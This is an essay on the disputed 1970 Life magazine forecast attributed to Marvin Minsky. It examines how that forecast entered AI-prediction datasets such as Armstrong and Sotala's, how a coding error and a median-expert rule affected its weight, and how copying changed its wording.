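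He concluded that hype peaked between 1956, the year of the Dartmouth Conference that launched the field, and 1973. Besides the forecasts by Good, Simon and Minsky, he cited two beliefs that made it seem reasonable to expect human-level AI soon. Some early researchers thought that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding intelligence in general. Some also expected to learn within a few years how people think. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

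Muehlhauser nevertheless puts the Life forecast among the examples that have given people an exaggerated idea of the early hype. The forecast is clear enough, but he questions whether Minsky said it, given Darrach's errors and the denials. His other main example is Simon's twenty-year prediction, which Simon certainly wrote but whose meaning Muehlhauser questions.

Muehlhauser can discount the quotation and still maintain that there was a peak in AI hype, because Good's guess of 1978 and Minsky's "within a generation" don't depend on Darrach's article. Without the quotation, though, he has little evidence that any leading researcher still expected human-level AI within a few years as late as 1970. His end date of 1973 rests mainly on other evidence, such as cuts in DARPA's funding and a critical report by James Lighthill, after which the British government stopped supporting AI research at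 all but two universities. Historians disagree about the timing. Muehlhauser notes that Russell and Norvig's textbook begins "a dose of reality" in 1966, while Nilsson called the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes".

Muehlhauser thinks he might well have been swept up in the hype if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject, mostly talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours of serious work, he thinks his views would probably have been closer to those of sceptics such as Shannon. His guess is also relevant to Darrach, who may have spent more than 15 hours on the subject but consulted only people working on AI about the forecast.

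### Darrach's entry in a forecast dataset

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed old forecasts statistically. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Sotala worked. Of these predictions, 95 could be read as giving a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year.

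Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, which Armstrong and Sotala took as strong evidence that experts were not predicting well. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths, and found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

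They cite Darrach's article in their opening paragraph as an example of the claim that AI is "just around the corner". They do not mention Minsky or his denial. Their sentence is about what "computer scientists, philosophers and journalists" have claimed, so citing the journalist is defensible. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh reuse the sentence almost unchanged in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), although the forecast in Life is not one of the five famous predictions they examine in detail.

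Darrach also has an entry in the database, almost certainly for the Life article. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) mentions the entry while explaining a mistake in the study. Armstrong and Sotala had found that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, but Grace found no column in their spreadsheet that separated the two groups. They had apparently used a column called "expert authority", which recorded how each prediction was made. The label seems to have covered both experts relying on their own intuition and non-experts relying on what experts told them. It applied to 62 predictions, the same as the number of experts in the paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

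Darrach was a journalist reporting what scientists had told him, so the "expert authority" label fits him well. But the mistake put him in the expert group, and Grace lists him among the people who seem to be in the wrong group. The error is less serious if Minsky made the forecast, because the group then contains an expert's opinion under a reporter's name. If Darrach invented it, the study counted a journalist's invention as expert opinion.

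The year assigned to the entry also depends on how the article is read. Armstrong writes in *AI timeline prediction data* that he took the midpoint of a range, rounded down, and used the median expert when a source collected several opinions. The midpoint of the Life forecast, rounded down, is 1975. If Armstrong treated the article as a collection of opinions, he could have reached 1985, since "give us 15 years" was a common remark among the researchers Darrach consulted. The 2012 paper does not print the year he chose. In *AI timeline predictions are we getting better*, an earlier post on the same data, he called some of his choices "somewhat arbitrary".

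The median-expert rule also gave surveys very little weight. Michie's poll of 67 computer scientists counted as one prediction, as did Minsky's disputed remark in Life. Grace noticed a second, identical entry for the poll in the dataset, which seems to have been added by accident through the paper by Firschein and his colleagues.

AI Impacts, the research project for which Grace was writing, later published a revised version. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains that the editors removed survey results, duplicates, entries that were not about general AI, and predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart. They also added some predictions, ending with 65. The explanation doesn't mention the Minsky dispute or whether the editors kept Darrach's entry. If the Life forecast had been listed under Minsky's name and his 1967 forecast was also in the dataset, the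 ten-year rule would have required the editors to remove one of them. The rule would not have affected the Life forecast if it was listed under Darrach's name.

AI Impacts found that the six predictions from before 1980 all had lead times below the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so about 1.6% of the time. If the Life forecast is one of the six and a reviewer removes it, the chance for the remaining five is about 3%. The early predictions would still look unusually optimistic, but the evidence would be weaker.

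The bigger problem is how the predictions got into the dataset. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. (He gives 29 for the remainder, but it must be 19 if the total is right.) Many of the futurists and interviews had links to MIRI, which commissioned the search. He concluded that nobody should draw strong conclusions from patterns in the data.

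### The trouble with comparing failures

Armstrong and Sotala thought it damning that failed predictions resembled the rest, because this suggested that recent forecasters were repeating earlier mistakes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* rejects this inference because short-range predictions fail sooner. If, in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person had predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty, then by the end of 2010 all three ten-year predictions would have failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. The failed predictions would therefore be more optimistic on average than the full set.

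The Life forecast is an extreme case of this. It could be counted as a failure from the end of 1978, whereas the median answer in Michie's survey, 50 years, could not fail until 2022. A study of failed predictions done in 2012 would therefore include the forecast attributed to Minsky but not the typical answer of the researchers Michie polled less than two years after the article appeared.

### What one disputed entry does to an average

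A small example shows how much the Life forecast can matter. Good's forecasts of 1959, 1962 and 1970 had central lead times of 20, 16 and 24 years. Minsky's 1967 forecast had a lead time of 30 years, if a generation is 30 years. The median of these four lead times is 22 years and the mean is 22.5. The table adds the Life forecast as a fifth entry, under several defensible readings of its date.

| Reading of the Life forecast | Its lead time in years | Median of all entries | Mean of all entries | Shortest lead time |
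|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | – | 22 | 22.5 | 16 |
| Middle of the range | 5.5 | 20 | 19.1 | 5.5 |
| End of the range | 8 | 20 | 19.6 | 8 |
| The colleagues' "15 years" | 15 | 20 | 21 | 15 |

Including the quotation lowers the median lead time by two years, whichever reading of "three to eight years" is used, and the mean by between 1.5 and 3.4 years. It lowers the shortest lead time far more, from 16 years to 5.5 with the midpoint reading. The quotation therefore makes little difference to a reviewer's estimate of what early forecasters typically expected, but any attempt to show how wildly optimistic they could be will depend on it heavily.

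The sample is only an illustration, because it is tiny, three of its four undisputed entries come from one man, and the forecasts are for different achievements, from a "really useful artificial brain" to a machine far beyond any human being. In a dataset of 65 predictions, a single entry would move the mean much less, but it could still be the shortest forecast.

### How copying has changed the words

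Most people encounter the quotation in a list or a popular history, where its wording may have changed. The most serious alteration is to the "pets" remark. American Heritage (2001), in a piece on the failed promises of AI, gives Minsky's genuine 1967 forecast and then says he was "cocky enough to add": "Within 10 years computers won’t even keep us ..."

American Heritage dates the remark to 1967 instead of 1970, omits the condition that computers have already gained control, and gives a ten-year deadline. In its version, people will not even be lucky enough to become pets. Ten years from 1967 is 1977, which is inside the window of the Life forecast, so somebody may have merged the two statements from Life and attached them to the earlier date. Minsky could also have made a separate joke on the same theme. American Heritage gives no source, so its version is poor evidence for either explanation.

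Other changes are small. AIWS.net has two versions of the same anniversary item, *This week in The History of AI*. One quotes Minsky as saying "In three to eight years", without Life's "from", and the other keeps the word. Both call the robot "Shakey the Dog". Armstrong and Sotala correct the spelling of "Shaky" in the article's title without saying so, and even Muehlhauser, who went back to the original, changed a word or two. None of these changes alters the forecast, but they show how easily wording drifts, and the denials concern words that had already passed through Darrach's reporting.

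Recent lists of AI predictions treat the quotation inconsistently. The entry *Marvin Minsky* in an online archive of failed predictions cites an interview in Life and attributes the error to the stalling of symbolic AI, which tried to build intelligence from explicit rules and symbols. This explanation assumes that Minsky made the forecast. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, compiled in August 2026, notes that he disputed the quotation, but because it allows only one prediction per person, it omits the 1967 forecast that he undoubtedly wrote. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* goes straight from Good in 1965 to Moravec in 1988, omitting both of Minsky's forecasts.

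### Scoring the forecast

The forecast failed, whoever made it. No machine with the general intelligence of an average human being existed by the end of 1978, and researchers were not close to building one. Muehlhauser quotes Crevier, who wrote that at the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine seemed no nearer than a decade before. The more cautious colleagues who told Darrach they needed 15 years were also wrong, since no such machine existed by the end of 1985 either.

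The failure was less obvious to people in the field before the forecast period had ended. McCorduck records that Danny Hillis visited the MIT laboratory as a freshman in 1974, found AI in "explosive growth" and wondered whether general-purpose intelligence could be far off. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger tasks. His recollection makes it a little easier to believe that someone at MIT could have expected such rapid progress in 1970, though Hillis was a new student and Minsky had been working on these problems for more than a decade.

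The tasks in the forecast look much less fanciful in late 2026. Language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, can read and discuss Shakespeare, tell jokes, and suggest how to handle a difficult colleague. Robots can do some of the physical work.

Meeting the forecast still requires a single machine that can do everything on the list. Even if one could do so today, the forecast would be wrong, because its latest date passed 48 years ago.

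### Whether to keep citing it

Reviews often treat the failure of the forecast as if it settled who made it and how many others agreed. But the missed deadline is not evidence of what Minsky told Darrach, and even proof that he made the forecast would not show that his colleagues agreed. He could have been an outlier, and Michie's survey suggests that by 1972 only a small minority expected human-level AI within eight years.

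There is still a good case for citing the forecast. Life printed it for a mass audience under a leading scientist's name, so it belongs in any history of what the public heard about AI, even if Darrach made it up. Darrach also reported that other researchers found the timetable only "somewhat wishful", which suggests that it was not absurdly far from opinion in the laboratories he consulted. A denial does not prove that a quotation is false, especially when the rebuttal is missing.

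The case against using the quotation is strongest when an author wants to show how badly experts predict. The forecast may not be an expert's, and people remember it because it is so extreme. Even if it is genuine, a reader who sees it without the survey will overestimate how optimistic the field was. Such an author also loses little by leaving it out, because Good's 1962 forecast, which he published under his own name, was for 1978, the last year of the Life forecast.
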